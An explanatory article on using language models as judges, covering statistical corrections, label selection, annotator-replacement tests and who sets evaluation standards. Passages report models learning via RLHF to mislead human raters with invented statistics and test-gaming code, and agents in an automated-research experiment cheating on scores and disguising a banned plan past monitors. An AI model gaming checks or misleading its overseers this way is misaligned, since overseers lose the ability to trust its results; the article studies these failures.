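The proof generalizes the example by holding the model's score and the agreement rate fixed and varying how the judge's mistakes divide between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. The correlation is highest at one of the two extremes. If the judge accepts every wrong answer, ρ² never exceeds 1/9. If it rejects every wrong answer and its agreement rate equals the model's score, as in the example, ρ² is 1 − 1/(2 × agreement rate), and the gain is twice the agreement rate. The gain approaches 2 only as the judge and the model both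 approach perfect accuracy.

The possible gains were usually even smaller in experiments with 2024 models. Dorner and colleagues graded MMLU answers against another model's answers instead of the official key, and replaced expert verdicts on MT-Bench with GPT-4's. The gain stayed below a factor of 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts raised the gain somewhat, but it was still below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

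The paper's subtitle, "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data", is broader than its theorem. If two models are evenly matched, the new model's score is its win rate, about 50%, and almost any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The theorem's assumption then fails, so its limit no longer applies. In the table above, which shows such a case, 90% agreement gives a gain of 2.78. Separately, human disagreement may keep a judge from reaching 90%.

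The limit also disappears when judging is easier than answering. If the judge in the example wrongly rejected only 50 right answers, the gain would be 4. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the model can raise the gain to at most 2/ε. How often judging is easier depends on the task. On JudgeBench, three of the four models that Tan and colleagues tested were about as good at judging as at solving, which fits the theorem's assumption.

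Sampling less uniformly could also help, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger on some topics. This helped little on MMLU's 57 subjects. The gain stayed below 2 on every subject when GPT-4 judged stronger models, and exceeded 2 on six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4.

### When the labelled sample doesn't match

PPI needs labelled items that resemble the ones being tested, but developers often reuse labels collected on an earlier model whose answers were better or worse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this biases PPI, even if the judge hasn't changed.

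Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. Half of a new model's answers are good, so the judge passes 60% of them. If 75% of the answers in the old labelled set are good, the judge passes 0.9 × 75 + 0.3 × 25 = 75% of that set, which matches the true share. PPI therefore makes no correction and estimates 60% for the new model, which is 10 points too high. If only 25% of the old answers are good, the judge passes 45% of them, 20 points more than the true share. PPI then subtracts 20 points and estimates 40% for the new model, which is 10 points too low.

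Lee and colleagues use an older correction, published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978, which estimates the judge's two error rates separately:

share of good answers = (judge's pass rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where q₁ is the share of good answers that the judge passes and q₀ the share of bad answers that it rejects. In the example, this is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 50%, whichever labelled set the developer uses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula and notes that it requires q₀ + q₁ to differ from 1. At exactly 1, the judge passes good and bad answers equally often, and its pass rate contains no information.

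This protection makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1 magnifies every sampling error. In one experiment in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), that number was 0.44, so an error of 1 point in the pass rate would become 2.3 points in the result. The paper compares this error-rate correction with a score-based one, which uses a learned mapping from the judge's scores to human labels. The score-based correction was much more precise when the labelled and test sets matched, but up to 14 points off when they didn't. The error-rate correction stayed within 1 point on average.

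Lee and colleagues calculate when their correction, given unlimited judge labels, beats using the same human labels directly on the test items. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be at least about 85% accurate, and the threshold rises if the share of good answers is far from one half. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, so whether the correction helps depends on the task as well as the judge.

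The method also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same from one set of answers to the next. This may not hold, because judges can favour related models, and in *A Coin Flip for Safety* one judge was less accurate on Llama's answers than on Gemma's. Labelling a fresh random sample for each new model is safer when a team has the resources, and weighted PPI then makes better use of the labels.

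### Correcting the training signal

A corrected average is enough for a leaderboard, but a policy trains on individual preference pairs. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, therefore apply the subtraction to the training loss. They start with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), in which each pair produces a loss that is larger when the policy favours the answer its label rejects. Their version, Debiased DPO, minimises

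average loss with AI labels on the large set + weighted average of (loss with the human label − loss with the AI label) on the small set.

Suppose the policy leans towards the longer of two answers. An AI label that also prefers the longer one gives a loss of 0.31, while a human label that prefers the shorter one gives 1.31. This pair adds the difference, 1, to the corrected loss, and training can reduce that amount by moving the policy away from the longer answer. When the person and the judge agree, the pair adds nothing to the correction.

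The weights matter when the human-labelled answers came from a different model than the answers in the large set. If the large set's model is twice as likely as the other model to write one answer in a pair and three times as likely to write the second, the pair gets a weight of 2 × 3 = 6. This works only if the human-labelled set covers the kinds of answer in the large set, because weighting can't make up for missing answers.

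The guarantees also assume that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that the policy is flexible enough to represent the best solution, and that the judge rarely disagrees with people. The part of the error bound due to the limited number of human labels is proportional to the square root of the disagreement rate. At 4% disagreement, this part is a fifth as large as it would otherwise be, and at 40% it is still 63% as large.

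Xia and colleagues also offer Debiased Identity Preference Optimization, a version that doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption. It directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the starting model's. Its error depends on the product of two other errors, one in the judge's preferences and one in the estimated source of the human-labelled answers, so the overall error stays small if either is nearly right. This version is slower because it needs new answers throughout training.

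Most of the experiments imitate a biased judge by flipping 40% of the correct labels at random. The researchers then restore the true label on 20% of the pairs. In the third row of the table, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, supplies the AI labels instead, and the larger Qwen3-30B stands in for people. The two models agree on 62% of pairs. The figures are win rates against reference answers, as judged by a model, at the least random setting tested.

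| Task and AI labels | Before preference training | Uncorrected mix | Debiased DPO | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random flips | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak model | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

On dialogue, the correction closed 92% of the gap between the uncorrected mix and fully correct labels when the errors were random, but only 60% when they came from a weaker model. The 60% figure is a better guide to practice, because random errors don't favour length, lists or anything else a policy could learn to exploit.

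The comparison also lacks a baseline policy trained only on the 20% of pairs with true labels, so the results don't show that the AI labels helped. The arithmetic for averages gives some reason to doubt that they did. With balanced verdicts and 60% agreement, ρ is 0.2, so even the best weighting is equivalent to having only 4% more human labels, and the unweighted correction is worse than having no judge. Training a policy differs from estimating an average, but Debiased DPO uses the unweighted correction. In the related experiments on the second method, adding weight to the human labels raised the win rate on summaries from 71.7% to 77.6%.

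### Choosing what people label

So far, people have labelled items chosen at random. This wastes human labels if the judge is nearly always right about some kinds of item and often wrong about others. For training data, Miranda and colleagues (2024) propose routing, which sends each preference pair either to a person or to a model. They train a predictor to estimate how good a reward model would be if trained on a given mix of human and AI labels, then use the predictor to find the pairs where a human label would help most.

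Routed labels can improve a training set, but a developer can't use them directly in PPI. Suppose the judge scores a difficult tenth of the items 20 points too high and the rest 2 points too high. Its average error is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 points. If people label only the difficult items, PPI subtracts 20 points instead of 3.8. The developer can fix this by having people label a random sample from both groups and weighting each group's average error by its share of the items.

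When the aim is only to learn how reliable a judge is, Unell and colleagues have people label a subset on which the judge's agreement with other models is typical. Their method, Metric Match, calculates how closely the judge's scores match those of several other models on the whole dataset. It then draws 20 random subsets, each as large as people can label, and keeps the one where the agreement is closest to the overall figure. If the judge's correlation with the other models is 0.70 overall, 0.55 on one subset and 0.69 on another, people label the subset with 0.69.

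Metric Match had a lower average error than random selection in 84% of comparisons, and the error was 18.7% smaller on average. On a medical dataset, it saved up to an estimated $1,041.67 in expert labelling. The method reduces random variation but doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate. It also assumes that if the models' agreement with one another on a subset is typical, their agreement with people on that subset will be typical too. If all the models overlook the same medical error, the method has no way to favour items that reveal it. Developers often need to know only whether a judge meets a minimum standard, and for that purpose the method beat random selection in 65% of comparisons.

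Neither method says whether to trust a particular verdict. Ba, Mancenido and Pan developed a score for that purpose, which they call SCUR, in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026). It applies to the majority verdict of a panel of judges and needs no human labels. A statistical model separates each judge's habits, such as a tendency to pick the first answer, from the panel's underlying preference on each item. The score combines three warning signs:

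- The panel's overall preference is close to even.
- Individual judges are unsure, or their confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' verdicts predict.
- Verdicts shift when the answers swap places or the rubric changes.

Each sign becomes a percentile between 0 and 1, relative to other items, and

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3).

An item at percentiles 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 gets a risk of about 0.66, compared with a plain average of 0.53, so one strong warning counts for more than it would in an average.

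On Chatbot Arena, the majority of 17 judges disagreed with the human vote on 34.3% of items. In the half of the items with the lowest risk scores, they disagreed on 19.5%. The rate in the other half must then be about 49%, which is no better than chance. When Ba and colleagues ranked items by a simpler measure of uncertainty instead, the rate in the low-risk half was 22.9%. On MMLU, the error rate was 23.0% overall and 6.2% in the half with the lowest risk scores. The improvement over simpler measures is modest, and two of the five test sets had fewer than 100 items.

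A developer could accept the low-risk half automatically and send the rest to people, which halves the human work. But 19.5% of the accepted Chatbot Arena verdicts would still differ from the human vote, and the risk score ranks items but doesn't measure how many are wrong. Having people label a small random sample of the accepted items would provide an estimate. It would also catch confident errors that the judges share, which a score built from their own behaviour can easily miss.

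### Whether a judge may replace an annotator

Many teams only want to decide whether a judge can replace a person for a given labelling task. In the alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025, several people and the judge label the same items. The test then sets aside each person in turn and checks whether that person's labels or the judge's are closer to the other people's labels.

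Suppose Anna and two other people label 100 items. The judge matches the other two at least as well as Anna does on 86 items, and Anna matches them at least as well as the judge does on 92, with ties counting for both. Anna is 6 points better, but the judge is cheaper, so the test allows it a margin chosen beforehand, say 10 points. The judge wins this comparison if a significance test shows that its shortfall is smaller than the margin. The team repeats the comparison with each of the other two people in Anna's place, and the judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

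This is a fairer standard than a fixed agreement rate because it accounts for how much people disagree on the task. But the result depends on who the annotators are. The same judge can pass easily when compared with careless crowdworkers and fail when compared with specialists. A generous margin also makes passing easier.

Passing doesn't mean that the judge's average is right. The errors of three people with different biases partly cancel out, but a judge that replaces all three has the same biases on every item. In the opening example, a judge with 85% agreement could well have passed the test while overstating the new model's win rate by 6 points. A team that replaced its annotators because the judge passed would still need a few hundred human labels for each new model to find that error.

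## Which human tasks can be removed from the feedback loop

"The human in the loop" can mean someone who writes the standard, labels examples, checks the judge or takes responsibility for the result. In the example about treating a burn, someone has to decide that a good answer recommends running water, mark which answers do so, check whether the judge's marks are right, and take responsibility if the trained model gives a patient bad advice. The few hundred labels that correct a judge's average are only part of this work.

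Models have taken over labelling more than any other task. In the Google experiments, policies trained on AI labels performed about as well as those trained on human labels, and in 2026 LLM judges graded around a million answers in a single training run. People still supply a small set of labels to tune or correct the judge. Xia and colleagues warn that simply mixing these labels into a much larger AI-labelled set generally doesn't remove the judge's bias and may reinforce it.

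Models also do part of the checking when they act as reference judges, monitor training logs and review rubrics. The evidence that these checks work comes from comparing their results with experts' verdicts, known answers or errors that researchers planted. Models can also draft the standard, such as a rubric for each prompt, but people still decide what the rubrics are for.

People are still responsible for the verdicts a model gives. A model can write an explanation of a bad verdict, but only a person or an organisation can pay compensation, lose a licence or resign.

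### The case for removing people

The simplest arguments for using AI to label data are that AI labels cost much less than human ones, follow the same instructions throughout, and are easy to redo when the standard changes.

Another argument is that human labels are often wrong, and that training a model on them can make people's later labels worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgements of two kinds of model before and after RLHF. One kind answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether it was right. The other wrote programs, which computing students had ten minutes to assess and could run their own tests on. The researchers knew the right verdicts because other readers had answered the questions without a time limit and each programming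 problem came with a full set of tests.

RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers more often. The table lists the reading task twice, once with a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and once with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments.

| Measure | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
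| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Human verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, people did worse than chance. They worked at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task both times and writing slightly more tests for the trained model's programs, but the wrong answers had become harder to spot. Some cited invented statistics, and the programs were less readable. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program had passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but contained a mistake that was easy to find.

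The models were small and from 2023, and nobody tested whether an LLM judge would have done better. People also set the correct answers for the reading task, so the experiment shows only that people are unreliable when rushed. A judge fine-tuned on human labels inherits the faults in those labels, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out.

When people make mistakes because they have too little time, a model could help them judge instead of replacing them. In critique, a model lists possible flaws in an answer and a person decides which are real. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person picks a winner. A reader with three minutes, too little time to search a long passage for contrary evidence, can still check one sentence that the opposing model quotes. In a 2024 experiment, Khan and colleagues found that debating with more persuasive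 LLMs led to more truthful answers. Wen and colleagues caution that researchers had tested few of these methods on subtle errors that mislead people. Debate also needs at least one side to have evidence the person can verify, which may not exist when the argument depends on expert knowledge.

In their paper on Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues wrote that their ultimate goal was to make human supervision more efficient, transparent and targeted, not to eliminate it.

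### Questions the judge cannot answer

A language model judge is least useful as a replacement for people when it doesn't know the answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each pair. One question is about how a two-year telephone lease affects a customer's accounts for 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start of April 2023 and $9,000 in each of the next two years. The correct method spreads the $21,000 evenly over 24 months, so the nine months in 2023 cost $7,875. An answer that recorded only the $3,000 she had paid would look reasonable to most readers.

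The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for these, and 15 of the 40 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning, so the researchers corrected them. Six models then answered all 200 questions. Three annotators marked each answer, and the researchers dropped the 14% of answers without a clear verdict.

Five of the models also acted as judges, comparing a correct answer with an incorrect one under three conditions: without a reference, with the judge's own answer as the reference, and with the human reference. The table gives Cohen's kappa between four of the judges and the annotators, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

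| Judge | Its own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

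On questions the judges couldn't answer correctly, a human reference answer restored most of the agreement, so the judges mainly lacked the correct answer. These questions are probably harder than the others, and might be harder to judge for other reasons too. Telling a judge to solve the problem first had helped GPT-4 with MT-Bench mathematics, but it doesn't help when the judge's solution is wrong.

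Part of the improvement may come from the study's design. The annotators also saw the human reference when they marked the answers, so a judge given the same reference would tend to agree with them even where the reference was wrong.

People may not have to write every reference answer. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues gave the judges GPT-4o's answer, which people had confirmed was right. When the judges marked single answers, their average kappa was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with the confirmed answer and 0.69 with a human-written one. A deliberately wrong reference lowered it to 0.21. Confirming a model's answer gave about two-thirds of the benefit of writing one, and the researchers conclude that it is sufficient. It can't help when the model has no correct answer to confirm. GPT-4o got 32% of the finance questions wrong, and those are the questions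 on which it most needed a reference.

Current models would answer many more of these questions, so the kappas are out of date. But developers test new models on questions that are difficult for existing ones, so the questions that need human judges change as models improve. In such tests, a model judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

### Rewards that a program can check

One option is to train on tasks that don't need human judgement, such as code that a program can test. Wen and colleagues found some support for this. When they trained models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human judgement, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

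But the reward that produced the misleading programs was also an automatic check. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, which has an average of 34 tests per problem. An automatic check removes the labeller and the judge, but the result depends on whether somebody has written enough tests to cover what the user needs, and no such tests exist for a travel post.

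### Automated researchers at Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which people set the tests and models did nearly everything else. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 one fault at a time, such as deception or sycophancy, and had them train a small open model to reduce it. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, wrote the code, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results.

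For each of three to five benchmarks, the researchers calculate what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. The final score is the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't succeed by fixing only the easy cases.

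The agents reduced all ten faults, and their top-scoring methods also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen. The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults that the researchers had proposed ideas for. However, the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. According to Anthropic's summary, automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. The 20% is an average over six people's proposals, and the best proposal came much closer to Claude's result.

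Starting from a human's idea also made little difference. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that began with a researcher's proposal with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and both groups reached similar scores. In this setting, people could stop suggesting methods without an obvious drop in scores.

People still had to define success. They chose the ten faults, selected and validated the benchmarks, decided which general abilities the training must not damage, and banned the agents from copying a stronger model or using benchmark data. These choices directly affected the outcome. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

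Models did much of the checking. One Claude Opus 4.8 monitor read each method's code before it ran, and another compared the code with the agent's written description. After the runs, a monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%. In most of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents had built training data that imitated a benchmark, or had disguised a banned plan. The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitors caught, and the agents ran on the same model that confirmed the cases. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of it, because the model's attempts still tend to show up in its written reasoning, but it warns that this may not hold for future models.

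In a follow-up experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to make an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 safer. This version hadn't been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Both figures come from Petri, a tool that tests for misbehaviour in simulated conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 had optimised against Petri, so the 65% may overstate the improvement. The comparison also covers only the ten chosen faults, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

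### A loop without an outside check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how, on research tasks without good benchmarks, even honest agents could produce work with systematic errors that neither they nor the people supervising them notice. The developers would then be confident in a model they had failed to align, whereas if they had found no solution, they would know it. Partly to avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues chose faults that benchmarks can measure, and they say their results may not extend to research that is harder to supervise.

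People can miss an error that all the models in the loop share. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers contain a mistake that every judge and monitor accepts. If people check 100 answers at random and always recognise the mistake, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one. But if they accept 65% of the wrong answers, as the rushed readers did after RLHF, the chance falls to 30%.

An outside check on a language model judge is useful only if its errors have different causes from the judge's and it can detect the judge's mistakes. People with enough time may meet both conditions, but so may an answer key, the result of running a program, or a record of what later happened to a patient. This weakens the argument that a person must read the answers, though somebody still has to decide which outside evidence counts.

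This matters for more than training. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings for its September 2026 index of how far it had automated its own research. If a model always overrates the contribution of models by the same amount, the level of such an index is wrong but its trend may still be right. If a newer model that overrates it more takes over the rating, the trend can be wrong too. Suppose models really lead 10 of every 100 tasks in both spring and autumn. If the old rater counts 10 and the new one counts 15, the index rises by half although nothing has changed. Having people rate a random sample of tasks from both periods would show whether the rise was real.

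### From crowd labels to expert standards

In some benchmarks for professional work, people write the grading rubrics instead of comparing answers. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), which tests agents on 25 financial tasks, experts define detailed rubrics and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies them, using tools to search company filings and read spreadsheets. One task, on Cisco's acquisition of Splunk, took a human expert 20 hours. A crowdworker with a few minutes to compare two such financial models couldn't tell which was sound. HealthBench similarly relies on rubrics written by physicians.

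Expert-written reference answers are affordable because they can be reused. Anthropic paid the researchers in its August experiment $150 an hour. At that rate, a reference answer that takes an hour to write costs as much as about 220 crowd labels at Google's estimate of 67 cents each. But an expert who spent five minutes marking each answer would cost $12.50 an answer, so writing a reference becomes cheaper after 12 answers, ignoring the small cost of the judge. Training uses far more answers than that. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy wrote 80 for every prompt.

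These figures explain why a developer might buy fewer labels and more rubrics, but they come from research projects and don't show how much AI companies spend on each. Automating parts of the expert's job can also save money. In Anthropic's experiment, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use. Five agents could therefore work for 48 hours for $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The agents' figure excludes the cost of the processors used to train the models.

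Writing a standard is also harder than applying one. Liu and colleagues note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, which is one reason RLHF collects comparisons. This advantage is lost with a rubric, because experts have to anticipate errors when they write it. A banker may see at once that a valuation is absurd but not have thought to list that error in the rubric. The medical policy whose answers became long and less accurate exploited this kind of omission. Experts therefore need to read some of the trained model's answers and revise the rubric.

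### Who may set the standard

Better judges would not settle questions on which people disagree about values. Suppose a judge could predict perfectly which of two answers about assisted dying most people in a country would prefer. Its labels would match a survey's, but the people whose views it predicted would not have agreed to let the majority decide what an assistant tells everyone, and they couldn't object to the result or change their minds. There is even less reason to let a real judge settle such questions, because some of its preferences come from its base model's pretraining and nobody chose them for this purpose.

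Human annotators don't solve this problem either. Companies usually hire them for their language skills and careful work, not to represent the people whom the model will affect. The instructions determine much of what annotators reward, so whoever writes them already has most of the authority. Replacing the annotators therefore sacrifices less legitimacy than it seems to, but it does remove evidence of disagreement. If a third of annotators reject what a principle seems to require, its author can learn that the principle is contested. The author can't learn this from a judge that gives equally confident verdicts in every case.

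A developer can respond by asking the public to help write the principles. People can then examine and challenge the source of the standard, but the judge still has to resolve conflicts between principles. Suppose 60% of participants vote for "give a direct opinion when asked" and 60% vote for "don't take sides on political disputes". Both principles pass, although perhaps only 20% of participants voted for both. When a user asks for a direct opinion on a tax reform, the judge has to choose between them, and the vote doesn't determine which should take priority. The developer could ask the same participants to decide a sample of such conflicts and add their decisions to the constitution as examples. It would still have to decide whom to invite and how to turn their votes into text.

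Somebody must also answer for individual decisions. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and an LLM judge's marks differed substantially from the examining committee's. The models are old now, and the difference doesn't prove that the committee was right. One of the human judges had a different objection, that AI may help with mechanical work but "what it must never do is decide for us". A committee can defend or change its mark when a candidate challenges it, and its members can face consequences for carelessness. Marking more accurately wouldn't make a model accountable in either way.

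Requiring a person to approve a judge's verdicts isn't enough to ensure that the person reviews them. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people who only correct a judge's output may start approving whatever it produces, and recommends that they write and audit the evaluation materials instead. Someone who approves 500 verdicts a day at 30 seconds each spends about four hours on the task, but 30 seconds is hardly enough to check a financial model that took an expert 20 hours to build. An organisation that wants a reviewer to be accountable for the verdicts would do better to select a few cases at random and give the reviewer time to decide each one before seeing the judge's verdict.
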